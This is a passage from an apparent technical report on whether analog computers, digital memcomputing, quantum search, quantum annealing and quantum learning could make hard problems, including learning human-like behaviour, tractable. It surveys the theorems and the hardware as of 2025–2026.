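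Gneiting and colleagues also tested a solver for the Ising problem, which is NP-hard. The task is to set each of N "spins" to +1 or −1 so as to minimise an energy, which some pairs of spins lower when they match and others lower when they differ. They estimate that 18-bit numbers give enough precision for about 15,000 spins, and that doubling the number of spins requires about one more bit. The cosine circuit needs another bit for every number added to the list, so noise is far less damaging to some analog methods than to others. The test doesn't show that the solver is efficient, because a run counted as a success if it matched the best answer the noise-free solver had found, which may not have been the best possible.

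### Digital memcomputing

Traversa and Di Ventra responded to the noise problem by making memcomputing digital. In *Polynomial-time solution of prime factorization and NP-hard problems with digital memcomputing machines* (2015), they describe circuits of logic gates that also work in reverse. An ordinary gate turns inputs into an output, but these gates push all their terminals towards a logically consistent combination. To factor a number, someone sets the output of a multiplication circuit to that number and waits for the inputs to settle. The inputs and outputs are bits, so reading them doesn't require measuring a voltage to thirty decimal places.

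They also argue that the energy grows only polynomially because every voltage and current stays within fixed limits. But they assume that the circuit settles in polynomial time, which is the claim in dispute.

Most of the evidence for digital memcomputing comes from simulations on digital computers. *Efficient Solution of Boolean Satisfiability Problems with Digital MemComputing* (2020) attributes the exponential energy cost of Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai's solver to chaos, and claims that digital memcomputing solves hard 3-SAT formulas without chaos. In *Implementation of digital MemComputing using standard electronic components* (2023), a simulated circuit with small component errors took time that grew roughly as the square of the number of variables. With larger errors, it remained reliable up to about 500 variables.

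These times are medians, so the experimenters could calculate them once the circuit had solved 51 of 100 formulas. The other 49 could have taken far longer, and worst-case hardness depends on the slowest formulas. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2025), in *Phase-Space Engineering and Dynamical Long-Range Order in Memcomputing*, found that solution times scale well across a wide range of parameter settings, but that the search is much less efficient when the settings are poor. Noise can also make the digital version fail, and *On the solvable-unsolvable transition due to noise-induced chaos in digital memcomputing* (2025) traces such failures to chaos.

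Even good simulation results would be a poor argument for new hardware. According to *Directed percolation and numerical stability of simulations of digital memcomputing machines* (2021), the time step a simulation needs shrinks only polynomially as the number of variables grows. If this were true of every formula, and the settling time were always polynomial too, an ordinary computer could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time by running the simulation, so P would equal NP and nobody would need the circuit. It is much more likely that the pattern fails on the hardest formulas, just as many digital methods work well on typical formulas but not on the hardest ones. *A Survey and Discussion of Memcomputing Machines* (2017) also finds little reason to think that memcomputing has settled P versus NP, but says that hardware could save a worthwhile amount of time and energy.

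### Theorems about noisy machines

Finding hidden resource requirements in many individual proposals doesn't prove that every analog machine has them. Several theorems cover whole classes of machines, but their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

The 1986 theorem by Vergis and colleagues on efficient digital simulation covers analog machines governed by equations of the form $dy/dt = f(y,t)$. If the digital computer works in time steps of length h, its error at the end of a run of length T, apart from rounding, is at most

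$$\frac{hR\,(e^{\lambda T} - 1)}{2\lambda}.$$

Here R is the largest second derivative of y, and λ limits how fast two nearby states can move apart. They assume that the machine is deterministic, that T is fixed, that λ grows at most logarithmically with the length of the input, and that people can read the answer to a fixed precision ε. The number of digital steps is then polynomial in R and 1/ε. They count R as a resource, so a machine with exponentially large R is not efficient.

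The theorem doesn't cover every analog machine because the factor $e^{\lambda T}$ can become very large. It is about 22,000 when λT is 10 and about $3 \times 10^{43}$ when λT is 100. In chaotic systems such as the satisfiability solver, nearby states separate exponentially fast, and larger problems take longer to solve. A digital computer may therefore need enormous precision to follow the exact path.

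But a noisy device can't follow its own ideal path either. Only the frequency of each outcome is reliable, and a digital computer can reproduce those frequencies by adding random noise of the same size. If the computer's own errors are much smaller than the noise, they hardly change the probabilities at each step, so they add up instead of multiplying. Noise therefore makes an analog machine easier to simulate, as long as every variable is noisy and no quantity becomes exponentially large.

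Noise also removes the extra power of Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, whose real-valued weights can encode the answers to uncomputable problems. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) note in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that analog machines that must withstand arbitrarily small disturbances have exactly the power of a Turing machine. Networks of a fixed size with a fixed amount of noise are much weaker. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that they recognise only regular languages, as Ben-Hur and Roitershtein recount in *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*. These are the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check. Such a machine can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but not whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets balances.

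Noise blurs nearby states together, so a fixed number of neurons has only finitely many distinguishable states. The theorem assumes that the noise doesn't shrink as inputs get longer and that the network must be right with a clear margin of probability. Maass and Eduardo Sontag later showed that Gaussian noise, which can occasionally push a neuron's value a long way, restricts the network even further. Its answer can then depend only on some fixed number of the latest symbols, because the noise eventually erases the effect of earlier ones.

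A laptop with a fixed amount of memory also recognises only regular languages, so the theorem is less damaging than it sounds. It rules out hypercomputation by a fixed noisy network, but it doesn't establish how quickly larger networks could solve larger subset-sum problems.

In *Space-Bounded Church–Turing Thesis and Computational Tractability of Closed Systems* (2015), Mark Braverman, Jonathan Schneider and Cristóbal Rojas define a system's memory as the most information it can carry from one moment to the next, so noisier voltages mean less memory. They prove that a digital computer can predict such a system's long-run behaviour using memory polynomial in the system's own. They assume that time moves in steps, that noise affects every step, and that a single step without noise is easy to calculate.

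With polynomial memory, such a system can therefore solve only problems in PSPACE, however long it runs. PSPACE contains NP, so the theorem leaves open whether a noisy analog machine could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. No theorem rules this out for all of classical physics. The case against it rests on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, the result of Vergis and colleagues for one class of machines, and the hidden resource requirements found in each proposal so far.

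### Analog hardware in 2025 and 2026

Most of today's analog hardware for AI does work that is already tractable. It mainly multiplies lists of numbers by matrices of weights, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. An in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a component. Voltages representing the input numbers drive currents through the components in each row, and the currents in each column add up. Multiplying by a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix takes a million multiplications, which the chip does all at once.

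It also needs a million components, and a digital chip with a million multipliers could finish in a few steps as well. The main saving is energy, because the weights stay in place instead of moving between memory and processor.

Four projects from 2025 show the size of the gains developers expect. Kalinin and colleagues at Microsoft built an optical computer in which light carries the variables and a modulator multiplies them by the weights. A group led by Zhong Sun at Peking University solved matrix equations on memory chips. Leroux and colleagues designed in-memory hardware for attention, the operation language models use to relate words to one another. Jelinčič and colleagues at Extropic designed a thermodynamic computer, which uses the natural randomness of its transistors to generate samples.

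| Project | Scale | Expected gain over digital chips |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's optical computer | Built with 16 variables and 256 weights | More than 100 times less energy per operation |
| Peking University's memory chips | Built for 16 × 16 matrices, with 24-bit precision | 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times less energy |
| In-memory attention | Simulated on a small language model | Up to 100 times faster, with up to 10,000 times less energy, for attention alone |
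| Extropic's thermodynamic computer | Simulated on a simple image benchmark | About 10,000 times less energy |

These gains are projections for larger or finished machines, not measurements of complete AI systems. Existing devices are tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of weights.

General-purpose analog computers, which solve differential equations as Bush's machine did, are also back on sale. Ulmann and colleagues report that the integrators in two systems from the company anabrid run about 100 to 10,000 times as fast as a standard integrator, which takes a second to accumulate one unit. Integrators on some single chips run more than a million times as fast as the standard one. Like any uniform speed-up, this reduces the running time but doesn't change how it grows with the size of the problem.

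Ising machines do attempt NP-hard problems. In one type, pulses of light circulate in a loop and represent the spins, and researchers have built a version with 100,000 of them. According to Gneiting and colleagues, such machines have successfully tackled particular classes of problems with thousands of spins. In the versions that scale, a digital chip calculates how the spins influence one another. The basic method often finds a good arrangement, but in general it misses the best one, however slowly the machine runs. (Quantum annealers attempt the same kind of problem with quantum effects.)

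Precision limits the energy savings. When thermal noise is fixed, making an analog signal twice as precise takes about four times the energy, so going from 8 bits to 24 multiplies the energy by about four billion. Neural networks often work well with 8 bits or fewer, so they suit analog hardware. The Peking group reached 24 bits by using components that store only three bits each, combining their results and repeatedly correcting them. This method is close to what a digital computer does.

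All the gains in the table are constant factors. For exhaustive search on subset sum, a machine 10,000 times more efficient could handle only about 13 more numbers for the same energy. But if the energy a task needs grows as $n^2$, a hundredfold saving allows problems ten times as large. The saving also has to apply to most of the work. If analog hardware replaces the part of a system that uses 90% of its energy, and makes that part a hundred times more efficient, the total falls only about ninefold.

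Analog hardware therefore matters for Dr. Ingenia only if learning to imitate people is tractable but takes too much energy. If learning takes more than polynomial time on a digital computer, nothing in these designs suggests that analog hardware would do it in polynomial time. If it takes polynomial time but a hundred times as much electricity as anyone can supply, a hundredfold saving could make the system possible to build.

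## Quantum computers and NP-hard search

A quantum computer can process every candidate answer in one operation, but getting the right one out is much harder. Popular articles often describe it as a machine that tries every answer at once, and in 2007 The Economist suggested that such machines could quickly solve NP-complete problems. *The Limits of Quantum Computers* (Aaronson, 2008) calls this a common error.

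### One answer per measurement

A qubit's state consists of two amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the probability of each is the square of its amplitude. For example, amplitudes of 0.6 and −0.8 give 0 with probability 36% and 1 with probability 64%. (Amplitudes can also be complex numbers, in which case the probability is the square of the amplitude's magnitude.) Measurement destroys the original amplitudes, so measuring the same qubit again reveals nothing more about them.

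The minus sign doesn't affect that measurement, but it can matter if the computer performs another operation first. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) compares one basic operation to flipping a fair coin. If a qubit starts at 0, the operation gives it an amplitude of $1/\sqrt2$ for both 0 and 1. If it starts at 1, the amplitudes are $1/\sqrt2$ for 0 and $-1/\sqrt2$ for 1. Measuring the qubit after one flip gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. But if a qubit that started at 0 is flipped twice before any measurement, its amplitude for 1 is ½ − ½ = 0 and its amplitude for 0 is ½ + ½ = 1, so the result is always 0, whereas a real coin is just as random after two tosses as after one. The two routes to 1 cancel and the two routes to 0 reinforce each other, which physicists call interference.

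For subset sum with a hundred numbers, the computer uses one qubit per number, with 1 meaning that the number is in the subset. It puts the qubits into a superposition in which each of the $2^{100}$ subsets has the same amplitude, $2^{-50}$. It can then add up all the subsets at once and set an extra qubit to 1 wherever the total equals the target. But a measurement shows only one subset, chosen at random, and whether its total equals the target. If there is just one solution, the chance of seeing it is about 1 in $10^{30}$, which is no better than guessing a subset and adding it up by hand. Aaronson counts this as another "implicit" solution, since the answer is one part of the superposition and nobody learns it.

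A useful quantum algorithm therefore has to make the right answer's amplitude large before the measurement. Quantum mechanics restricts how it can do this, because amplitudes change only by linear operations. If the parts of a superposition were parallel universes, Aaronson explains, linearity would stop the universe with the solution from simply telling all the others. (Some altered versions of quantum theory lack this restriction.)

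### Why factoring is different

Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 91, for example, it can use the powers of 3. Dividing them by 91 leaves remainders of 3, 9, 27, 81, 61 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 6. The power halfway through the period is $3^3 = 27$. Its square leaves a remainder of 1, so $27^2 - 1$, which equals 26 × 28, is a multiple of 91. 26 shares the factor 13 with 91, and 28 shares the factor 7. Not every starting number works, but a random one has a good chance.

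For a number with hundreds of digits, the period can be far too long to find by listing remainders. Shor's algorithm puts a huge range of exponents into superposition and computes the remainder for all of them. Measuring the remainder then leaves only the exponents that produce the measured value. If the remainder is 27, these are 3, 9, 15, 21 and so on, spaced six apart. The quantum Fourier transform combines their amplitudes so that they cancel almost everywhere except at values that reveal the spacing. A measurement gives one of these values, and a short classical calculation usually recovers the period from it.

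All the remaining exponents contribute to the same pattern, so it doesn't matter that a measurement shows only one value. But in subset sum with a single solution, only one of the $2^{100}$ subsets is useful, and there is no known pattern among the subsets for interference to bring out.

According to Aaronson's 2008 article, Shor's algorithm can factor an n-digit number in about $n^2$ steps. Spiropulu and Neven (2026) estimate in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* that a quantum computer could factor a 2,048-bit number in hours, while a classical supercomputer using known methods would need trillions of years.

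### Grover's algorithm

Grover's algorithm needs no pattern. It requires only a way to check whether a candidate is right. Suppose there are ten numbers, and exactly one of their 1,024 subsets has the right total. Each subset starts with an amplitude of 1/32, the square root of 1/1,024. The algorithm then repeats two operations:

1. Check every subset in superposition and reverse the sign of the right one's amplitude.
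2. Calculate the average amplitude and reflect every amplitude about it, so that one that was below the average ends up equally far above it.

After the first operation, the right subset has an amplitude of −1/32 and the others still have 1/32, so the average is just below 1/32. The reflection leaves the others almost unchanged but raises the right one to about 3/32. The next repetition raises it to about 5/32. In general, the probability of measuring the right answer among N candidates after k repetitions is

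$$\sin^2\big((2k+1)\theta\big), \qquad \text{where } \sin\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}.$$

| Repetitions or guesses | Chance of success with Grover's algorithm | Chance of success by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 37% | 1% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 4.9% |

The algorithm should stop after about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt N$ repetitions, because further repetitions shrink the amplitude again. *An information-theoretic analysis of Grover's algorithm* compares this count with the average of N/2 guesses a classical search needs. The square root appears because each repetition adds about $2/\sqrt N$ to an amplitude, whereas each classical guess adds only 1/N to a probability.

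### From 2,800 years to ten days

To search $2^{100}$ candidates, Grover's algorithm needs about $9 \times 10^{14}$ repetitions, far fewer than the $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ checks that exhaustive search can require. At 10,000 repetitions a second, a quantum computer would still take about 2,800 years.

That assumed speed is probably optimistic. Each repetition has to add up the numbers in a candidate subset and then undo the addition, because leftover intermediate results would prevent interference. With a hundred numbers of about a hundred binary digits each, this takes roughly 20,000 elementary operations. Designers of superconducting quantum computers often allow about ten microseconds for each error-corrected operation that must wait for the previous one. A machine that ran all the operations in sequence would therefore complete only about five repetitions a second.

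| Repetitions a second | Time to search $2^{100}$ candidates |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6 million years |
| 10,000 | 2,800 years |
| 1 million | 28 years |
| 1 billion | 10 days |

Adding machines speeds up quantum search less than classical search. If a hundred quantum computers each search a hundredth of the candidates, they finish only ten times sooner than one would alone, because search time grows with the square root of the number of candidates. Cutting a 2,800-year search to one year would take almost eight million machines.

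Even a very fast quantum computer would soon take too long as problems grew. For 200 numbers, Grover's algorithm needs about $10^{30}$ repetitions, roughly as many steps as exhaustive search needs for 100 numbers.

Some classical algorithms are also much faster than exhaustive search. For subset sum, the classical method that splits the list into two halves takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, the same growth as Grover's algorithm. A quantum computer can also split the list. Given 100 numbers, it stores the sums of all subsets of 33 of them, about 8.6 billion sums, then uses Grover's algorithm to search the subsets of the other 67, checking whether the stored list contains the amount needed to reach the target. This takes about $10^{10}$ repetitions, or 11 days at 10,000 a second, but it requires a memory that the computer can search in superposition. The number of steps grows as $2^{n/3}$, which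 is still exponential.

Something similar happens with 3-SAT. In 1999 Uwe Schöning found a classical method that takes about $1.33^n$ steps, while Grover's algorithm over all possible assignments takes about $1.41^n$. Applying Grover's idea to Schöning's method reduces the steps to about $1.15^n$. The classical algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 take fewer steps than all three, but only on inputs too large for any computer.

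### The limit on black-box search

No quantum algorithm can search much faster than Grover's if all it can do is test candidates. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that such an algorithm needs on the order of $2^{n/2}$ tests to search $2^n$ candidates. Christof Zalka later proved that Grover's algorithm is exactly optimal.

The proof compares two runs of the same algorithm, which makes T tests on a list of N items. In the first run, no item is right. Each test spreads a total probability of 1 over the N items, so T tests spread a total of T, and at least one item receives no more than T/N. In the second run, that item is the right one. The runs can differ only through the part of each test that falls on this item. If $q_t$ is the item's probability at test t, that test changes the computer's state by a distance of at most $2\sqrt{q_t}$.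 Between tests, quantum operations preserve the distance between two states, so at worst the changes add up:

$$\text{total change} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} 2\sqrt{q_t} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{T \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t} \;\le\; \frac{2T}{\sqrt N}.$$

To give reliably different answers, the two runs must end a fixed distance apart, so the number of tests, T, must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt N$, where N is the number of items. With $2^{100}$ items and a trillion tests, the runs end less than 0.002 apart, and the probability of any particular answer differs between them by less than 1%. A quantum computer can't amplify tiny differences exponentially the way a chaotic analog machine can.

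Aaronson proved that black-box search still takes more than polynomial time if the quantum computer starts with a polynomial-size quantum state prepared in advance for inputs of a given length. This holds even if preparing the state took exponential time.

But the theorem covers only algorithms that treat the problem as a black box. A program that solves 3-SAT can read the formula as well as test assignments. In simpler formulas, with only two parts per condition, testing alone might take about $2^n$ tests to find the one assignment that works. But a program that reads such a formula can solve it in polynomial time by following its implications (if this part is false, that one must be true).

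Bennett and colleagues therefore stress that their result does not rule out NP being contained in BQP. Similarly, theorists have known since the 1970s that P and NP differ in a black-box setting, but this has not settled P versus NP.

The claim that BQP does not contain NP is thus a conjecture, and it has less support than its classical counterpart. If BPP contained NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. *The Acrobatics of BQP* (Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer, 2021) lists as an open question whether it would also collapse if BQP contained NP. According to *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, even proving the quantum conjecture on the assumption that P ≠ NP seems far out of reach. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, written after the run of AI proofs that November, Aaronson (2026) expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. As far as anyone knows, such a proof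 would still leave open whether quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The quantum version of the argument about Dr. Ingenia needs the quantum conjecture, which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

### Quantum problems outside NP

BQP, the class of problems quantum computers can solve efficiently, seems to contain problems that even a machine able to solve every problem in NP could not solve efficiently. Quantum computers therefore probably don't rank between ordinary computers and machines that solve NP-complete problems.

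The best evidence comes from a problem called Forrelation. A computer gets two black boxes, f and g, that each answer +1 or −1 for every string of n bits. It must decide whether f and g are independent and random, or whether g is correlated with the Fourier transform of f. The transform measures how closely f matches each of $2^n$ simple patterns, such as "+1 when the first and third bits are equal", and each measurement depends on all the values of f. A quantum computer can do noticeably better than guessing after using each box once, and repetition makes it reliable. A classical computer needs about $2^{n/2}/n$ uses.

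Raz and Tal (2018), in *Oracle Separation of BQP and PH*, proved the much stronger result that, in the black-box setting, no machine from any level of the polynomial hierarchy can solve a variant of this problem in polynomial time. NP is only the first level of that hierarchy above P. Aaronson and colleagues built on this result to construct a black-box world in which P equals NP but quantum computers are still far more powerful than classical ones. Black-box results can mislead, since theorists have proved that some complexity classes are equal even though they differ in certain black-box worlds. Still, these results give no reason to think that a machine good at quantum problems would also be good at NP-complete ones.

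A proof produced by AI in November 2026 supports the idea that large quantum speed-ups usually require structure in the problem. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the conjecture implies that quantum computers answering yes-or-no questions about a black box need at most polynomially fewer queries than classical ones on most inputs.

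The reason is that after T queries, a quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits inside the box. By the theorem, some single bit substantially influences this polynomial unless it is nearly constant. A classical computer can look up that bit, then look for the next influential one, until the answer hardly depends on the rest.

Aaronson points out that the proof doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose black box is periodic and therefore far from random, or the simulation of molecules, which generally uses no black box. Some social media posts had taken the proof to mean that quantum computers have no advantage at all. The proof also doesn't cover problems that ask for a solution instead of a yes or no. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an artificial problem of this kind, where solutions are easy to check and a quantum computer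 can find them exponentially faster than a classical one, even with a random black box.

### Adiabatic computing and annealing

People often need only a good solution, not the best one, but many approximation problems are NP-hard too. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, among other results. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard classical technique gives.

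One of them is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A classical method from 1995 always finds a division with at least 87.8% of the maximum number of such links. A polynomial-time quantum algorithm with a better guarantee would mean that NP lies inside BQP. If NP does not lie inside BQP, quantum computers can still beat classical ones on particular kinds of network, but not on every network.

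Adiabatic quantum computing, which Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed in 2000, encodes a problem's solution in the lowest-energy state of a physical system, as soap-film computing does. The computer starts in the lowest-energy state of a simple system, then slowly changes that system into the one that encodes the solution. If the change is slow enough, the computer stays in the lowest-energy state throughout, so it never gets stuck in a local minimum with higher energy.

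The time this takes depends on the gap between the two lowest energies. As a rough rule, halving the smallest gap makes the run take four times as long. If the smallest gap halves with every added variable, the time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Farhi's group simulated the adiabatic method on problems with up to about 20 variables, and its running time appeared to grow polynomially. Wim van Dam, Michele Mosca and Umesh Vazirani then constructed 3-SAT formulas on which the basic version of the method provably takes exponential time. In these formulas, a wide valley leads to an assignment that satisfies most of the conditions, and an exponentially small one leads to the solution. Ben Reichardt found formulas on which the adiabatic method takes polynomial time while simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random changes, takes exponential time. But Aaronson notes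 that other classical methods solve Reichardt's formulas easily. In 2010, Peter Young, Sergey Knysh and Vadim Smelyanskiy ran larger simulations and found that a growing share of random cases had very small gaps.

Quantum annealers, such as D-Wave's, carry out a noisy version of this process with thousands of qubits. In 2025 Humberto Munoz-Bauza and Daniel Lidar tested one on a family of Ising problems, accepting answers about 1% worse than the best. As the problems got larger, the annealer's running time grew more slowly than that of the classical method they compared it with. Within months Pawłowski and colleagues reported that a different classical method, which simulates chaotic motion, scaled at least as well.

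### Algorithms for approximate answers

The quantum approximate optimization algorithm, or QAOA, alternates between operations that favour good solutions and operations that mix the candidates. In 2014 it gave a better guarantee than any known classical algorithm for one type of constraint problem, but researchers soon found a classical algorithm with an even better guarantee.

In 2024 Ruslan Shaydulin and colleagues studied the problem of finding a sequence of N +1s and −1s that resembles shifted copies of itself as little as possible. From simulations of up to 40 qubits, they estimated that QAOA combined with Grover's idea would find the best sequence in about $1.21^N$ steps, against $1.34^N$ for the best classical method they knew. For N = 100, that is about $2 \times 10^8$ steps instead of $5 \times 10^{12}$. This speedup could be useful in practice, but the time would still grow exponentially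 with N.

Decoded quantum interferometry, which Stephen Jordan and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to Shor's algorithm. It uses the quantum Fourier transform to give better solutions larger amplitudes. To do this, the computer has to solve a related problem of correcting errors in a coded message. The method works well when the code has a fast decoder.

Its best example is a curve-fitting problem in arithmetic with remainders. At each of many points, half of the possible values are acceptable, and the task is to find a polynomial of limited degree that takes acceptable values at as many points as possible. Suppose the polynomial can match any chosen values at a tenth of the points. The best classical method that Jordan's group knew gets those points right and about half of the others by luck, for a total of 55%. The quantum algorithm gets about 72%. Matching this with known classical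 methods would take more than polynomial time.

Engineers already know how to decode the corresponding code, but most optimisation problems don't have such structure. Jordan and colleagues also tested a less structured problem, on which their algorithm beat simulated annealing but lost to a classical program tailored to the problem. Later in 2025, Eric Anschuetz, David Gamarnik and Jonathan Lu argued that the algorithm needs structure to have an advantage and that classical methods do better on typical random problems.

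Spiropulu and Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing team, cite both methods and write that quantum computers can find equally good solutions in quadratically fewer steps than classical computers for many problems, and sometimes in exponentially fewer. The exponential claim depends on which classical methods are currently known, so a better one could weaken it. Neither quantum method is known to solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

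### Quantum hardware in 2026

Qubits lose information through contact with their surroundings, so a long computation needs error correction, which spreads each logical qubit over many physical ones. In 2024 Google stored one logical qubit on its Willow chip, using square grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 data qubits plus others that detect errors. Each enlargement roughly halved the error rate. With the largest grid, an error occurred in about 0.14% of correction cycles, which took about a microsecond each. In November 2025 the company Quantinuum reported 48 error-corrected logical qubits on a machine with 98 physical ones.

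Willow has also calculated how information spreads through a quantum system, and Spiropulu and Neven say it outperformed classical supercomputers at this task. The calculation didn't require error correction, and it simulated quantum physics rather than solving an NP-hard search problem. In early 2026, Spiropulu and Neven still described existing processors as noisy and treated factoring large numbers as a future use.

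Factoring is a nearer goal for quantum computers than NP-hard search. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. By 2025 Gidney had reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. IBM plans to deliver a machine in 2029 with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million operations. Searching $2^{100}$ subsets with Grover's algorithm would take about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, more than a hundred billion times as many as that machine could run.

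Better error correction would not remove this obstacle. If each increase in grid size kept halving the error rate, as on Willow, a logical qubit made of tens of thousands of physical qubits could be reliable enough for the whole search. But at 10,000 repetitions a second, the search would still take 2,800 years.

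## Quantum computers in learning and planning

AI systems rarely find a good program by testing candidates one after another, so the limits on quantum search don't settle whether quantum computers could learn or plan better than classical ones. Learning requires collecting enough examples and processing them. Quantum computers do little to reduce the number of examples needed, but for some kinds of data they seem to make the processing tractable when it is intractable for a classical computer.

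### Learning from ordinary examples

Servedio and Gortler proved in *Equivalences and Separations Between Quantum and Classical Learnability* that quantum and classical learners need polynomially related numbers of queries. *A Survey of Quantum Learning Theory* (2017) gives the bounds behind this result for a learner who has a list of possible functions and identifies the right one by querying its value at chosen n-bit inputs. Suppose the list has |C| functions, and let γ be the fraction of the remaining functions that the best query is sure to rule out in the worst case. A classical learner needs at most about $\log|C|/\gamma$ queries. A quantum learner needs at least about $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, for much the same reason as in Grover's search, and at least about $\log|C|/n$, because one answer carries only about n bits. So if a quantum learner needs Q queries, a classical one needs at most about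 $nQ^3$.

A quantum computer may, however, need far less time to process the examples. Servedio and Gortler also showed that, if factoring is intractable for classical computers, a quantum computer can learn some functions in polynomial time that a classical computer cannot.

A closely related task uses cube roots. Let N be the product of two large secret primes. Each example consists of a number y and one bit of its cube root, which here means the number whose cube leaves remainder y when divided by N. If N is 55, the cube root of 9 is 4, because 4³ = 64 leaves remainder 9. Anyone who knows N can produce such examples by picking a number and cubing it, so they give a classical learner no information it couldn't generate itself. A learner that succeeded could be used to find cube roots, which cryptographers believe is intractable without the prime factors.

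A quantum computer can find the factors, 5 and 11, with Shor's algorithm. From them, the learner can calculate an exponent that undoes cubing, which here is 7. For example, $9^7$ = 4,782,969 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 55. The learner can then write the exponent into an ordinary program, so it needs a quantum computer only for training, and a phone could make all the later predictions.

In 2021 Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme designed a classification task based on discrete logarithms. Dividing the powers of 2 by 11 leaves remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. The discrete logarithm of a number is its position in this list, so the logarithm of 8 is 3. The task puts half of the list, from a secret starting point, into class A and the rest into class B. If class A is the first five numbers, the classes of 1 to 10 in ordinary order are B, A, B, A, A, B, B,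 A, B, A. With a prime of several hundred digits instead of 11, a polynomial-time classical learner that did noticeably better than guessing would provide a polynomial-time method for discrete logarithms, and nobody knows one. A quantum computer can use a version of Shor's algorithm to put the numbers back in list order, where the two classes are easy to separate.

Even a classical computer that knew the secret starting point couldn't classify a new number in this task. In *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners*, Gyurik and Dunjko (2023) find that the known separations largely depend on functions like this one, which are hard to evaluate rather than hard to identify. Those separations are less relevant to Dr. Ingenia, because van Rooij and colleagues grant that a fast classical program for human-like behaviour exists, and her whole difficulty is identifying it. But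 Gyurik and Dunjko also prove two separations in which identifying the function is the hard part.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, some learning problems are intractable for classical computers but tractable for quantum ones. Anyone who argues that human behaviour is intractable to learn therefore has to say for which kind of computer. These examples give no reason to think the difference matters for human behaviour, since they all rely on a number theory problem hidden in the data.

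### Learning from quantum examples

Theorists also study learners that receive quantum examples, each of which is a superposition of all $2^n$ inputs paired with their correct answers. Measuring a quantum example gives one ordinary random example, but a quantum computer can make the inputs interfere before the measurement.

*Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram, 2019) reviews what can be learned from quantum examples when all inputs are equally likely. If the answer is whether the sum of certain bits in an n-bit input is odd or even, a quantum learner can identify those bits from one quantum example. A classical learner needs about n examples, which is still easy. A more useful case is learning rules of the form "fever and rash, or cough and no fever", with polynomially many alternatives. Nader Bshouty and Jeffrey Jackson showed that a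 quantum computer can learn these rules in polynomial time from quantum examples, while the best known classical method takes more than polynomial time from random examples. A classical learner can also learn them in polynomial time if it can choose the inputs.

*Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* (Oliveira, October 2026) proves a separation between quantum and classical learning without any unproved assumption. It constructs functions that a quantum computer can learn in polynomial time from quantum examples, to an accuracy that no polynomial-time classical learner can match even if it chooses its inputs. But the accuracy is barely above one half, by an amount that shrinks faster than $1/n^d$ for every fixed d. One permitted excess is $n^{-\log_2 n}$, or about $10^{-30}$ for n = 1,000. Such an accuracy would not meet even the very low standard that van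 Rooij and colleagues set for Ingenia.

Oliveira also explains why a similar result at useful accuracy would be much harder to prove. If NP lay inside BPP, a classical computer could use random examples to find a program almost as accurate as the quantum learner's. Proving such a result would therefore also prove that NP does not lie inside BPP, the unproved assumption behind the original argument about Ingenia.

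Quantum examples are an odd model of learning from people, because recordings and text show what somebody did in one situation at a time. Nobody can collect a superposition of what people would do in every possible situation.

### Networks that quantum computers probably can't learn

Shor's algorithm breaks the codes that theorists had used to show that small circuits are hard to learn, so those proofs don't apply to quantum learners. Arunachalam and colleagues replaced them with proofs based on a problem called learning with errors. The task is to find secret whole numbers from many equations such as

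$$14a + 15b + 5c \approx 8 \pmod{17},$$

where each equation may be off by a small amount. If the equations were exact, Gaussian elimination would solve them quickly. With errors, each round of elimination combines and enlarges them until they hide the answer. Many modern codes meant to withstand quantum computers depend on this problem, which is closely related to finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Ring learning with errors is a more structured version that needs less computation to use.

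| What the learner has to learn | Accuracy it must reach | Intractable for quantum computers if |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer networks of threshold units, with inputs from any distribution | Slightly better than chance | Learning with errors is |
| Threshold networks with some larger fixed number of layers, with uniformly random inputs | Slightly better than chance | Ring learning with errors is |
| Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers, with uniformly random inputs | Clearly better than chance | Ring learning with errors takes close to exponential time |

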